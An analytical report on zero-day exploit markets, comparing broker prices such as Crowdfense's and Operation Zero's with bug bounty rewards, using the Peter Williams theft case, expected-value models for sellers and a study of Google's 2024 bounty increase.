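In the best-known purchase by a police agency, the FBI paid $900,000 in 2016 for a way past the passcode of an iPhone 5C that had belonged to Syed Rizwan Farook, one of the San Bernardino shooters. In 2021 the Washington Post identified the seller as Azimuth Security, an Australian firm. The FBI already had the phone, so the tool did not have to reach it over the internet. The remote exploit chains on the brokers' lists do have to, which makes them harder to build, so the $900,000 can't be used to check their prices.

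Documents that Edward Snowden leaked show that the US National Security Agency budgeted $25.1 million for covert purchases of software vulnerabilities in 2013, but no list of those purchases is available. Exploits then sold for $40,000 to $250,000 each, so the budget would have paid for about 100 to 600 of them. At Crowdfense's 2024 prices, it would buy three to five zero-click iPhone exploit chains. The agency may not have spent the whole sum, and the figure leaves out bugs that its own staff found, so it is better evidence that the agency regularly bought exploits than of how many it held.

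### States that pay for access

Governments that buy access as a service pay according to the number of targets. According to a leaked 2016 price list, NSO charged new customers $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones or Android phones, which comes to $115,000 per phone. Adding 100 more phones cost $800,000, or $8,000 each. NSO could charge much less for each additional phone because it had already paid for the exploits. Mexico's government says it spent $61 million on NSO's software under 31 contracts.

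At the cheap end, files that leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for the state, include a $55,000 contract for breaking into Vietnam's economy ministry. Access to a single email inbox cost between $10,000 and $75,000. The ministry contract was worth little more than half of what Crowdfense offers for one Cisco exploit. i-Soon may have used known bugs, stolen passwords or tools it already had. Breaking into a well-defended AI developer might cost far more, but the contract is a good reason to doubt that a state must pay millions for every important target.

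### The terms of a sale

Brokers' contracts usually contain conditions that reduce the seller's expected payment. The most detailed examples come from the prosecution of Peter Williams, an executive at an American defence contractor who secretly sold exploits to Operation Zero between 2022 and 2025. Zero Day describes his contracts using court documents.

The buyer tests the exploit before paying. Operation Zero generally promised Williams an initial payment once it had determined that his code worked. The seller has to reveal a lot for this test, so a dishonest buyer could keep the code and refuse to pay, and an anonymous seller of stolen code can hardly complain in public. A researcher who sends a bug to a bounty program takes a similar risk, but a company that runs a public program has a reputation with researchers to protect.

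The rest of the price comes in instalments, and under Williams's contracts the later ones generally depended on the code continuing to work. In June 2025 he agreed to sell one exploit for $500,000, with $300,000 to be paid first and two further payments of $100,000 each. If the maker had fixed the bug soon after the first payment, Williams could have lost the other $200,000. Hacking Team also paid for Toropov's first Flash exploit in three monthly instalments, of 50, 25 and 25 per cent. A contract price is therefore also a maximum, which the seller earns in full only if the bug stays secret for long enough.

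Sellers can also earn money for support. In one case, Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month, and his first contract promised more money if he updated the exploit to keep it working. An exploit may fail when the product's maker changes its software, even for an unrelated reason, and the seller then has to repair it. Someone who reports a bug to the maker has no such work after the fix.

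An exclusive sale gives one buyer sole use of an exploit. The Fortinet seller asked twice as much for exclusivity, because every additional customer who uses an exploit makes it more likely that someone will detect it and alert the product's maker. An exclusive sale also means giving up income from other buyers. At Toropov's prices, three non-exclusive sales of the Adobe Reader exploit would have earned more than one exclusive sale.

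Exclusivity is hard to enforce in a secret market. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero, a Russian firm. Zero Day says the firm may have been reselling his tools, and the US government says the firm sold them to at least one unauthorised user.

Middlemen take a commission. In 2012 a dealer known as the Grugq sold an iPhone exploit to a US government contractor for $250,000 and kept 15 per cent, so the developer would have received $212,500. In 2019 another dealer, Maor Shwartz, said he charged 17 per cent on deals with companies and 15 per cent on deals with governments. Brokers such as Crowdfense can instead earn a margin on resale, but they don't publish resale prices.

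### Eight components stolen from Trenchant

Williams worked for Trenchant, a unit of the contractor L3Harris that sells exploits to the US government and close allies. He copied code from its isolated network to a portable drive and approached Operation Zero in April 2022 under the name John Taylor. In October 2024 Trenchant promoted him to general manager. The same month it learned that some of its tools had leaked, and it assigned him to oversee the internal investigation. FBI agents confronted him in August 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026.

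The case is the best public evidence of what a broker has recently paid, but reports about it mix up three sums of money.

The contracts were worth up to $4 million. Williams received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. That figure could be a little low. Zero Day reports that the court documents put his initial payments at more than $1.3 million and don't give the total he collected.

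The third sum, $35 million, is Trenchant's alleged loss. It is easy to mistake for a price, particularly because an FBI official accused Williams of "stealing and reselling $35 million of cyber trade secrets" in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. The figure began as Williams's own estimate. Zero Day reports that he told the FBI two of the eight stolen items, which prosecutors called Items 1 and 3, were worth about $35 million. Prosecutors then asked the court to make him repay that amount, but in May 2026 it ordered him to pay $10 million on top of the $1.3 million he already owed, according to Zero Day.

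A tool can be worth far more to the company that sells it than a broker will pay a thief for it, because the company can sell it repeatedly. Hacking Team paid around $40,000 for a Flash exploit and invoiced the US Drug Enforcement Administration $575,000, which included full access to its zero-day exploits. Williams agreed to sell Item 1 for an initial price of about $240,000, though he thought Items 1 and 3 were together worth $35 million to Trenchant.

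The two sale figures give very different averages for the eight components:

$4 million contracted ÷ 8 = $500,000 per component

$1.3 million received ÷ 8 = $162,500 per component

Neither describes an ordinary deal well. Williams signed a $2 million contract in December 2023, so one component accounts for half of the total. Another was the $500,000 contract of June 2025. With the $240,000 for Item 1, they total $2.74 million, which leaves about $1.26 million for the other five components, or roughly $250,000 each. This estimate is rough because some contracts included later payments for updates and support.

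The money Williams received is even less informative about individual prices. He had collected the $300,000 first payment on the June 2025 contract. If $1.3 million was all he ever got, at most $1 million came from the other seven components, including the one with the $2 million contract. Operation Zero would then have paid at most half of its largest contract more than a year and a half after signing it. Nobody has explained publicly whether the bug was fixed, the payments were late or the schedule was long.

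### Comparing Williams's payments with the $20 million offer

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* divides Operation Zero's $20 million offer by Williams's average payment to conclude that the advertised price was 124 times the actual one. It calls this gap "the single most important data point in modern pricing analysis". The arithmetic is about right, but the two numbers measure different things.

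The $20 million was for a full chain of exploits that would take over a phone without any action by its owner. Williams sold components, and prosecutors have never revealed what any of them attacked, so there is no evidence that he had the parts for such a chain, let alone a working one. Even among Crowdfense's advertised prices, a full Chrome chain is worth 15 times as much as an exploit that gives administrator privileges on Windows. A chain price will therefore be much higher than a component price even if the broker is honest.

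The dates also don't match, because Williams signed his first contract in April 2022, almost a year and a half before the $20 million offer. Operation Zero agreed to pay him slightly more than its published maximum at the time, which was about $200,000 if the compilation is right. The $20 million offer may have ended before he was caught. The later offer of $2.5 million was 15 times his average payment and only 5 times his average contract. The gap therefore ranges from a factor of 5 to a factor of 123, depending on which offer and which average are compared, so it is not much use as a measure of how far brokers exaggerate.

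Williams was also an unusual seller. Prosecutors said he went to Operation Zero because it paid the highest rates on the open market, but he was selling stolen code under a false name and was in a poor position to bargain. His lawyer told the court that he sold only the tools he thought least likely to cause harm. If that is true, Trenchant's most valuable exploits may not have been among the eight. The FBI also interrupted the payments. Agents confronted him a month before the last instalment on the June 2025 contract was due in September.

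His $2 million contract is more useful for judging the broker's advertised prices. According to Zero Day, a court document describes the amount as "consistent with a public bug bounty" that the buyer had advertised in September 2023. That may mean that Operation Zero had agreed to pay its published price for that kind of exploit, or only that $2 million fell within the announced range of $200,000 to $20 million, which would cover nearly any serious exploit. Either way, a broker signed a seven-figure contract for a single component, though there is still no proof that it paid a seven-figure sum for one.

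### Sanctions

On the day of the sentence, 24 February 2026, the US government sanctioned Operation Zero, Zelenyuk, Special Technology Services, Advance Security Solutions and three associates. It used a law against the theft of trade secrets for the first time. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), the sanctions freeze any property the targets have in the United States and generally forbid Americans to do business with them.

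Since the sanctions, an American researcher could break the law by selling Operation Zero an exploit that is entirely her own work. The court convicted Williams of stealing trade secrets, a charge that would not apply to her. The broker may have to pay more to attract sellers who are subject to American law, or rely on those who aren't. The State Department thinks Zelenyuk set up his company in the Emirates partly to get around earlier sanctions on Russian banks, so the new sanctions may not stop him from paying people elsewhere.

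The Treasury Department also accuses Operation Zero of seeking ways to extract personal details and other sensitive data that people upload to AI applications such as large language models, The Hacker News reports. The accusation concerns users' data, not model weights, but it means that a broker whose customers include the Russian government has already taken an interest in breaking into AI services.

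## Putting the two prices on the same footing

Crowdfense offers up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit chain, 70 times the $100,000 base maximum of OpenAI's bounty. This ratio doesn't show what a researcher gives up by reporting a bug, because the two buyers want different things from her.

### What a broker gets for the extra money

Brokers advertise prices for the best exploit they could hope to receive. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *Zero Day Markets with Mark Dowd* (2024), Dowd, who founded Azimuth Security, discussed Zerodium's offer of up to $2.5 million for an Android exploit chain and said that almost nothing a broker comes across will live up to the best case. A buyer would want to know which makes of phone the chain works on, whether it freezes the phone if the attacker guesses the wrong model, and whether it needs a radio base station near the target.

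Much of the difference between the two prices is due to engineering. According to Dowd, raising an exploit's success rate from about 70 per cent to more than 95 per cent on a wide variety of phones is often most of the work. A bounty hunter can usually stop once the exploit works on a test device. The buyer of an exploit chain also needs every critical part of it, whereas the maker can fix each bug separately and so has a reason to pay for the parts.

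The buyer may also expect a lot of service. LevelBlue, a security company, reproduced an advertisement for a Windows exploit priced from $95,000. The seller promised the source code, a detailed explanation of the bug, free updates for versions of Windows on which the exploit failed, and help with fitting it into the buyer's own tools. Such work can be expensive. *Hacking Team* (Tsyrklevich, 2015) describes how the Italian firm of that name found in testing that its $80,500 Adobe Reader exploit didn't work on 64-bit Windows 8.1. The specification didn't cover that version, and the developer offered to add it for another $30,000.

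An exploit chain still needs maintenance after delivery. In *What Is a Bug Worth?* (2026), Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, gives the hypothetical example of a $7 million chain that costs $200,000 a month to maintain. A year of maintenance would cost about a third of the chain's price.

How much sellers charge for exclusivity varies a lot. Toropov asked about three times as much for an exclusive exploit as for a shared one, so exclusivity made up about two-thirds of his exclusive price. Another broker asked $105,000 for an exclusive Firefox exploit and $84,000 for a shared one, so exclusivity made up only a fifth of the exclusive price.

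Exploits for bugs that are already public cost far less. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, collected prices for such exploits from a Russian criminal forum. They ranged from $150 to $8,000, about what bounties paid for comparable bugs or somewhat more. These exploits were tools for infecting large numbers of ordinary computers, so they were probably cruder than what brokers sell, as well as less secret. Still, their prices suggest that the largest gaps between exploit prices and bounties are specific to secret, high-quality exploits.

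### The seller's expected return

To compare the two offers, a researcher needs to estimate what she would have left on average after refusals, missed payments and costs. For a bounty:

expected value = chance of acceptance × expected award − cost of reporting

The expected award is what she thinks the company will actually pay for this bug, which may be far below the advertised maximum. A sale has more terms:

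expected value = price × (1 − commission) × chance of acceptance × expected share of instalments − cost of extra work − cost of legal risk

The extra work is whatever the buyer requires beyond a bounty report, including support after the sale. The cost of legal risk is the chance of legal trouble multiplied by how much that trouble would cost the seller.

The following inputs are illustrative. A broker agrees to pay $1 million for an exploit and takes a 15 per cent commission. The chance that the buyer accepts the exploit after testing it is 60 per cent. The buyer then pays half at once, a quarter after three months and a quarter after six, and stops paying if the maker patches the bug. The chance of a patch is 4 per cent a month. The researcher spends $150,000 on the extra work whether or not the buyer accepts. Legal risk is set at zero for now.

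The bug has a 0.96 chance of surviving each month, so the expected share of the instalments is:

0.50 + 0.25 × 0.96³ + 0.25 × 0.96⁶ ≈ 0.917

The sale is then worth:

$1,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.917 − $150,000 ≈ $318,000

Suppose the maker would pay $250,000 for the same bug, with an 80 per cent chance of acceptance and a negligible cost of reporting. The bounty's expected value is then $200,000. The ratio between the two offers is 4 to 1 in headline price but about 1.6 to 1 in expected value.

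The table shows how the value of the sale changes with the chance of acceptance and the chance of a patch. The researcher does better with the bounty wherever the sale is worth less than $200,000.

| Chance that the buyer accepts | 1% monthly chance of a patch | 4% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $515,000 | $473,000 | $322,000 |
| 60% | $349,000 | $318,000 | $204,000 |
| 45% | $224,000 | $201,000 | $115,000 |
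| 15% | −$25,000 | −$33,000 | −$62,000 |

If the monthly chance of a patch is 4 per cent, the order of the two prices reverses when the chance of acceptance falls just below 45 per cent. If the chance of acceptance is 60 per cent, the order reverses when the monthly chance of a patch reaches about 21 per cent. The seller is less exposed to patches than to rejection because she collects half the price before the monthly risk of a patch begins.

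### Are the inputs realistic?

*Shaping the future 0-day market*, a presentation by Zapparoli Manzoni for Crowdfense, reports that out of 100 submissions, 30 reached testing, 15 were approved and only 5 were good enough for customers to use in the field. With a 15 per cent chance of acceptance, the sale in the example would lose about $33,000. But the 100 presumably include many hopeless submissions, and a researcher with a solid exploit would do better. Half of the submissions that reached testing were approved. With a 50 per cent chance, the sale is worth about $240,000, or only 1.2 times the bounty.

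Sales also fall through before testing. Hacking Team's $95,000 deal for a Windows exploit apparently did, because the emails about it stopped before testing began and the broker later listed the exploit as still available. Hacking Team also lost interest in the $200,000 Adobe Reader chain when it learned the price. Tsyrklevich found no sign that the company bought anything from that broker, so neither sum should count as a price actually paid.

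The evidence on patches is mixed. Zapparoli Manzoni puts the average life of an exploit at three to six months for important phone targets, nine months for desktop software and at least twelve months for network equipment. If the chance of a patch is the same every month, an average life of three to six months means a monthly chance of roughly 17 to 33 per cent. The sale in the example would then be worth between $154,000 and $221,000, about the same as the bounty.

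The same presentation claims that 93 per cent of the 125 exploits Crowdfense handled in 2019 were still unknown to the affected products' makers after ten months. That implies a monthly chance of discovery of only 0.7 per cent and raises the value of the sale to about $352,000. Crowdfense attributes the longer life to its own testing and maintenance, which it has an interest in promoting. The 4 per cent used in the example lies between the two estimates, but may be optimistic for a phone exploit.

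Some brokers pay over a shorter period than the example assumes. The Register's *So you've got a zero-day* (2018) describes a typical schedule in which the seller gets half at once, a quarter after 30 days and a quarter after 60, which would raise the value of the sale to $345,000. However, a seller can lose more than the unpaid instalments if the bug is patched. When Adobe patched Toropov's third Flash exploit within a month of the sale, he gave Hacking Team a new exploit for free.

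Sellers don't always pay the commission. Shwartz (2019), in *Selling 0-days to governments and offensive security companies*, explained that he added his 15 or 17 per cent to the price the buyer paid. On those terms, the example is worth about $400,000.

A researcher can also offer the exploit to the broker first and report the bug if the buyer turns it down. In the example, the added 40 per cent chance of falling back on a bounty worth $200,000 brings the total to about $398,000. She can't report the bug first and sell the exploit later, because the maker will fix the bug. But the fallback is risky, because by then the buyer has tested the exploit, and another researcher may have reported the bug during the two or three weeks that Shwartz says buyers take to validate it.

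Legal risk favours the bounty. Shwartz told researchers that reporting a bug to the software's maker was no problem under export rules, while selling an exploit abroad could require one licence to market it and another to sell it. In the example, an expected legal loss of $118,000 would cancel the sale's advantage. A researcher who saw a 2 per cent chance of a prosecution costing her $6 million in earnings, fines and time in prison would have an expected loss of $120,000, slightly more than that advantage.

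The bounty's inputs can also be wrong. If the researcher expects $100,000 instead of the full $250,000, the bounty is worth only $80,000 and the sale is worth four times as much, the same ratio as between the headline prices. This is a realistic possibility because companies rarely pay their maximums. The adjustments in the example narrow the gap mostly because they apply many discounts to the broker's price and few to the maker's.

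### Comparing the same class of target

A fair comparison must also use the same kind of target on both sides. The table compares current maximum bounties with Crowdfense's 2024 offers. The last column gives the bounty that would make a researcher indifferent between reporting a bug and selling it to a broker, with the example's other inputs, including $150,000 of extra work.

| Class | Bounty maximum | Broker maximum | Headline ratio | Bounty that would match |
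|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone chain, zero-click | $2 million (Apple), over $5 million with bonuses | $7 million | 3.5 to 1 | $3.9 million |
| Chrome chain on a desktop computer | $250,000 (Google) | $1.5 million | 6 to 1 | $690,000 |
| Escape from a virtual machine | – | $500,000 | – | $105,000 |
| Cisco or Fortinet edge device | – | $100,000 | – | None needed, because the sale loses money |
| A company's own web service | $100,000 before bonuses (OpenAI) | No published price | – | – |

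The iPhone chain has the largest broker price, but Apple may be closer to matching it than the table suggests. The $150,000 estimate for extra work is surely too low for a product this complicated. If upkeep costs $200,000 a month, as in Ellis's hypothetical case, six months would cost $1.2 million and the matching bounty would drop to $2.6 million. If the monthly chance of a patch is also 20 per cent, in line with Crowdfense's figures for phones, the matching bounty is about $1.6 million, less than Apple now offers. This assumes an 80 per cent chance that Apple would pay $2 million for a qualifying chain, but its largest known awards are $500,000.

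Google looks less competitive, since it would have to nearly triple its Chrome maximum to match the sale in the table. The gap may be even wider for unfinished chains. Apple pays at most $10,000 for running code inside Safari's sandbox. Shwartz estimated in 2019 that a Chrome exploit that stayed inside the sandbox was worth $300,000 to $400,000 if it worked about 95 per cent of the time, took about three seconds and ran on many configurations. The ratio is at least 30 to 1, but it is only indicative because the figures are for different browsers in different years. A gap makes sense, though, because a buyer that already has a way out of the sandbox can combine it with the new exploit to get a working chain.

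Published prices are sometimes lower than brokers' private estimates. Shwartz valued an exploit that gave an intruder administrator privileges on Windows at $250,000 to $500,000, while Crowdfense offered $100,000 in its 2024 list. Demand may have fallen, or Crowdfense's price may be for a lower grade of exploit.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and cloud companies run many of them on each physical server. An escape lets an attacker who controls one virtual machine reach the server and potentially other customers' machines. At Crowdfense's price of $500,000 for an escape, the example implies that a bounty of just over $100,000 would match the sale. This figure depends heavily on the cost of the extra work. If that were only $50,000, the matching bounty would be about $230,000.

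For edge devices, a $100,000 sale leaves about $47,000 on average before the cost of extra work, so a researcher would sell only if that work was cheap. This fits the view that edge-device exploits are relatively easy to make, since their long life should otherwise make them valuable. Prices for home routers don't seem to have risen much. According to Tsyrklevich, a broker was asking $80,000 for a non-exclusive exploit against Netgear routers in 2014, and Crowdfense offered $50,000 for home router exploits in 2024. These figures don't prove that the price fell, because the first is an asking price and the second is a buyer's offer.

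### Bugs in a company's own web service

Neither the Crowdfense offers above nor Shwartz's estimates include a price for a bug in one company's own website or online service. But bounty hunters mostly work on the web. In 2019 Shwartz put web bugs at 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities reported through HackerOne. The average awards on such platforms therefore mostly reflect bugs for which brokers publish no price.

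One explanation is that the operator runs the only copy of the service and can fix it immediately. After Apple fixes an iPhone bug, attackers can still use it against people who haven't installed the update, but a bug in ChatGPT's servers is gone for everyone once OpenAI fixes it. An attacker who wants to read messages for a year would pay much less for a bug that could stop working without warning.

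Fast fixes can't be the whole reason brokers prefer phone exploits, because an operator can't fix a bug it hasn't noticed, and an unnoticed bug can last for years on a server just as it can on a phone. Two other reasons are plausible, though no broker has publicly confirmed them. A buyer can test a phone exploit privately on its own phones, but usually has to test a web exploit on the operator's servers, where it may leave traces in the logs. A phone exploit also works against many targets, while a bug in one company's service gives access only to that company's systems and customers.

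i-Soon's sales of access to email inboxes show that there is demand for the data web services hold. Ellis argues that a customer who wants someone's location, email and messages may find them in a cloud backup without attacking the phone. Crowdfense's method for assessing the risk of an exploit also had a category for web applications, including forums and social media, although that could mean software that many websites install. Brokers advertise few prices for bugs in a particular web service, but that doesn't mean nobody will pay to break into one. Someone who needs to copy a file only once also has little reason to care if the operator fixes the bug a week later.

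This makes the 70 to 1 ratio of little use for judging OpenAI's bounty. OpenAI pays for bugs in its own products, while Crowdfense's $7 million is for an attack on Apple's. A researcher with an iPhone chain would compare Crowdfense's offer with Apple's $2 million. Someone with a serious bug in ChatGPT can't sell it to Crowdfense as a phone chain, and her best offer from a buyer who would keep it secret could be higher or lower than OpenAI's $100,000 maximum. i-Soon's prices for access to one person's inbox are all below that maximum, at $75,000 or less, but a serious ChatGPT bug might expose every account.

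### Price, value and the cost of finding a bug

A researcher who cares only about money should prefer the offer with the higher expected return. The buyer's decision depends on how much the exploit is worth to it and what else it could do with the money.

Guo, Hata and Babar (2020), in *Revenue Maximizing Markets for Zero-Day Exploits*, model a seller with one exploit and two kinds of buyer. Attackers want a late fix because they get value from the exploit from the time they receive it until the maker fixes the bug. The maker wants an early fix because it gets value from the fix until the end of the exploit's natural life. Several attackers can use the same exploit, but it becomes worthless to all of them once the maker has it. In the paper's recommended auction, the seller shows the exploit to the attackers first, and they bid to delay its disclosure to the maker, which gets it sooner if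 they bid too little.

The model assumes that the maker fixes a bug as soon as it learns of it, which real companies often fail to do. Even so, it shows that the example understates the effect of patches by holding the exploit's price constant. When the monthly chance of a patch rises from 4 to 20 per cent, the average life of an exploit falls from 25 months to five. An attacker who values every month of access equally would then be willing to pay only a fifth as much, while the seller's expected share of a fixed price falls only from 92 to 69 per cent. Buyers who expect quick patches will therefore offer less.

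Cheaper alternatives also limit what a buyer will pay. Dowd said that intelligence customers want an effect, such as getting a particular file, and don't necessarily need full control of the phone. Pesoli and colleagues point out that attackers who can steal a password or recruit an insider may not need an expensive exploit. Shwartz warned sellers that even a valuable exploit may have no buyer if everyone already has an equivalent.

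An attacker's cost of finding a bug is a separate question from the bug's price. In 2014 Hacking Team hired Eugene Ching, a researcher in Singapore, for about $60,000 a year to develop exploits. About eight months later he delivered one that raised an intruder's privileges on Windows, and received a bonus of about $20,000. His salary for those months plus the bonus came to about $60,000, compared with the $95,000 that Hacking Team had negotiated with a broker for an exploit of the same general kind. Ching already had a working demonstration when they met, so the $60,000 leaves out much of the cost of finding the bug.

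Failed searches are the other missing cost. Shwartz said that a company could hire many researchers, spend millions and find nothing. If each search costs $100,000 and one in ten finds an exploit, each exploit costs $1 million on average, even though the records for the successful search would show only $100,000.

AI can make searching for bugs cheaper without lowering the price of a finished exploit chain by as much. According to Pesoli and colleagues, in early 2026 Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts by one of its models to exploit bugs in Firefox, and got two crude exploits. It ran them in a test environment with security features removed, and Firefox's other defences would have stopped them. Newer models may do better, but the $2,000 per exploit doesn't include making it reliable, escaping the sandbox or keeping it working.

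An attacker with its own researchers will buy an exploit only if that looks cheaper or faster than making one. A broker's price is therefore weak evidence of what such an attacker spends. In-house research also limits what a higher bounty can achieve. A company can persuade an independent researcher to report a bug by offering her more than a broker would, but it can't outbid a spy agency for a bug that the agency's own staff found. In that case, a bounty helps only if somebody else finds the same bug and reports it.

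## Whether higher rewards bring in better bugs

Economists use supply elasticity to measure how sellers respond to price. Here, it is the percentage change in bugs reported divided by the percentage change in reward. If a company doubles its rewards and gets 20 per cent more bugs, the elasticity is 0.2.

*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) made the first careful estimate of how rewards affect the number of reports, using HackerOne's data to build an economic model of bounties. The version held at Stanford puts the elasticity of reports with respect to rewards at between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median. It also found that new programs reduce the number of reports to existing ones, so some of the reports a company gains by paying more may be ones that other companies lose. But these estimates concern only the number of reports, and a company worried about strong attackers would rather have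 one report that closes off a serious attack than a hundred minor ones.

### Google's increase of July 2024

The best evidence on bug quality comes from Google, which raised the rewards in its main bounty in July 2024, the first substantial increase since 2013. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the bugs reported before and after the change. All six authors have Google affiliations, and they used internal records that outsiders can't check.

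The program mostly covers Google's own websites and online services. The table shows the advertised maximums for the most sensitive of them.

| Type of bug | Before | From July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Running code on Google's servers | $31,337 | $101,010 |
| Unrestricted access to files or a database | $13,337 | $75,000 |
| Logic flaw that gets around a major security control | $13,337 | $13,337 to $50,000, depending on the data exposed |
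| Running code in a user's browser or app | $7,500 | $20,000 |

Rewards for the lowest-priority services hardly changed, so the increase widened the gap between rewards for different bugs as well as raising rewards overall. This gave researchers who already knew Google's systems a new reason to work on the hardest targets.

The data cover 957 bugs that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates and kept only bugs that Google's reviewers classed as vulnerabilities. They included bugs in Google's cloud products, which got a separate program with similar rewards in October 2024. For comparison, they used two Google programs whose rewards stayed about the same since 2022, one for abuse of its products and one for its open-source software. The comparison group has 367 bugs from 199 researchers, few of whom also took part in the main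 program.

For their main statistical analysis, Wang and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design. They fitted one line to the monthly bug counts up to June 2024 and another to the counts from July onwards, then measured the gap between the lines in July. If nothing else changed at that point, the gap is the effect of the higher rewards. They also tested whether the second line was steeper than the first, because a researcher who starts looking in July may not find anything until October.

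Because the data end in 2024, it is safer to assume that nothing else changed. AI tools for finding bugs became popular in 2025, and several other companies changed their rewards. Wang and colleagues knew of no major change at Google's main competitors during the study, but they couldn't check every outside program or what brokers were offering.

### More bugs in the most sensitive places

The total number of bugs rose by about 13 a month, or 37 per cent. The regression also estimated the jump in July at about 13, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2.5 to 28.6, so the data are compatible with no effect. When Wang and colleagues removed the cloud bugs, which had been about 40 per cent of the program's total, the increase disappeared. The launch of the cloud program may have caused some of the increase by attracting publicity. In December 2024, Google also offered a large grant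 to a small group of its best researchers, which drew them away from ordinary bug hunting and may have hidden a real increase elsewhere.

The evidence is much firmer for the top tier, which covers services where a bug could have global impact. Google had been receiving one such bug every three months, and after the reward increase it received more than three a month. In the regression, the rate jumps by about two a month in July and then rises gradually, and both estimates are statistically significant. The rise remains when the cloud bugs are excluded.

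The average payment for a top-tier bug rose from $7,417 to $16,626, or 124 per cent. The number of bugs rose by 900 per cent, so the elasticity is:

900% ÷ 124% ≈ 7.2

Wang and colleagues estimate the elasticity of the number of top-tier bugs with respect to the average payment for them at 7.24, with an interval from 2.20 to 32.44. The interval is so wide because there were very few bugs. The monthly averages imply about six top-tier bugs in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it. With so few bugs at the start, the result also depends heavily on the formula. Measuring each change against the midpoint of the before and after figures, a common alternative, gives an elasticity of about 2.1 from the same data. It's safe to say that the number of top-tier bugs grew faster than the average payment for them, but nobody should use 7.24 to plan a budget, because it implies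 that multiplying rewards by six would bring in 37 times as many bugs.

The elasticity was 1.34 for high-merit reports, which reviewers marked as exceptionally good and which often describe something new. For bugs of high or critical severity, it was only 0.24. The estimates were 2.16 and 0.26 in an earlier version of the paper, so the high-merit estimate in particular depends on how the analysis is done.

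The tier describes the service a bug is in, severity describes the attack it allows, and merit partly reflects how well the researcher wrote the report. A larger reward could therefore produce more high-merit reports just because researchers wrote them more carefully. The weak result for severity also weakens the case that Google got more of the bugs a strong attacker would choose. But such an attacker would be most interested in top-tier services, and the increase from six bugs in 18 months to 20 in six months is hard to explain by better writing.

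Google's reviewers assigned all three labels, and the July 2024 table also redefined the most sensitive category. That category used to cover applications through which an attacker could take over a Google account, and now covers a list of top-tier domains and anything with global impact. If reviewers used the top label more freely after the change, part of the increase comes from relabelling.

The comparison programs provide some evidence that Google wasn't just receiving more bugs everywhere. Their total rose by only 11 per cent, from about 15 bugs a month to 16.5, with no statistically significant change in any type. But their average payment rose by 76 per cent even though the advertised rewards didn't change. Average payments evidently vary a good deal with the mix of bugs received, and this can affect every elasticity in the study because each has an average payment in its denominator.

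Google got the extra bugs cheaply. Its monthly spending on top-tier bugs rose from about $2,500 to $55,400, an increase of roughly $17,600 for each additional bug. As a share of the advertised maximum, the average payment fell from nearly a quarter to a sixth.

### Who found the additional bugs

Wang and colleagues divided the researchers into newcomers and veterans, who had reported something to the program before. Veterans found fewer bugs in total after the increase, which is normal because some always drop out. But they found more top-tier bugs and wrote more high-merit reports, so they seem to have moved their effort to the targets that now paid better.

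Newcomers contributed to the increase in every category. The number of people submitting a first report didn't rise significantly, and most of them still never found a real bug. The increase among newcomers came from a small group who were unusually productive in their first six months. Several people had high counts, so one exceptional person can't explain the increase.

The reason these people arrived is less clear. They may have been more skilled than earlier newcomers, worked harder because the rewards were higher, or moved from another company's bounty program. In the last case, other companies would lose some of what Google gained, as the HackerOne data suggest. Google's records don't show what any of these newcomers had done before, so someone who used to sell exploits to brokers would look the same as a talented student.

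Wang and colleagues suggest that two types of researcher use the program. Incidental researchers come across bugs while using Google's products for something else, and need only enough money to make writing a report worthwhile. Professional researchers treat bug hunting as a serious source of income and choose targets accordingly. Most participants are incidental, and paying them more doesn't lead them to more bugs, which would explain why the overall elasticity is about 0.2, close to the HackerOne estimate, even though the top-tier elasticity is far higher.

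An appendix follows the program up to September 2025. The total number of bugs kept growing, but top-tier and high-merit bugs tapered off later that year. Wang and colleagues think these bugs may have become harder to find after researchers had found so many in late 2024. If so, a higher reward partly clears a backlog, and an elasticity measured over the first six months overstates the lasting effect. More newcomers also joined in 2025, which could be a delayed response to the rewards or a result of better AI tools. The comparison programs no longer help to separate these two explanations, because Google added AI products to one of them that year.

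### The case for paying less than a broker

Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounties and later advised the Pentagon on its program, calls the idea that a bounty has to match what attackers pay "a broad misunderstanding" (Wittes, Moussouris and Patja, *Katie Moussouris on Bug Bounties*, 2024). She says many researchers want the bug fixed, perhaps because they use the product or want to fly without worrying about the bug.

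Researchers also have selfish reasons to accept less from a bounty than a broker would pay, apart from avoiding the extra work that a finished exploit requires. CyberScoop's *The bug bounty market has some flaws of its own* mentions that people who sell exploits for attacks get no public credit and often work in a legal grey area.

Survey evidence partly supports the idea that higher rewards bring in better bugs. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, found that money was the most important benefit for bounty hunters, both as a general motive and when they chose between programs. Hunters also valued the chance to learn and legal safe harbour, which is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. They valued reputation much less. The survey covered people who already hunt for bounties,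 so it is weak evidence of what would persuade someone who sells to brokers to report bugs to a bounty program instead.

Given what hunters told Akgul and colleagues, a shortage of skill or findable bugs seems to explain the low elasticity on HackerOne better than researchers' concern for reputation does. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) takes the low elasticity as a sign that reputation matters more to researchers than the bounty does. That doesn't follow, because even a researcher who cares only about money won't report more bugs at a higher price if she can't find any more, or if the extra reward doesn't justify months of harder work.

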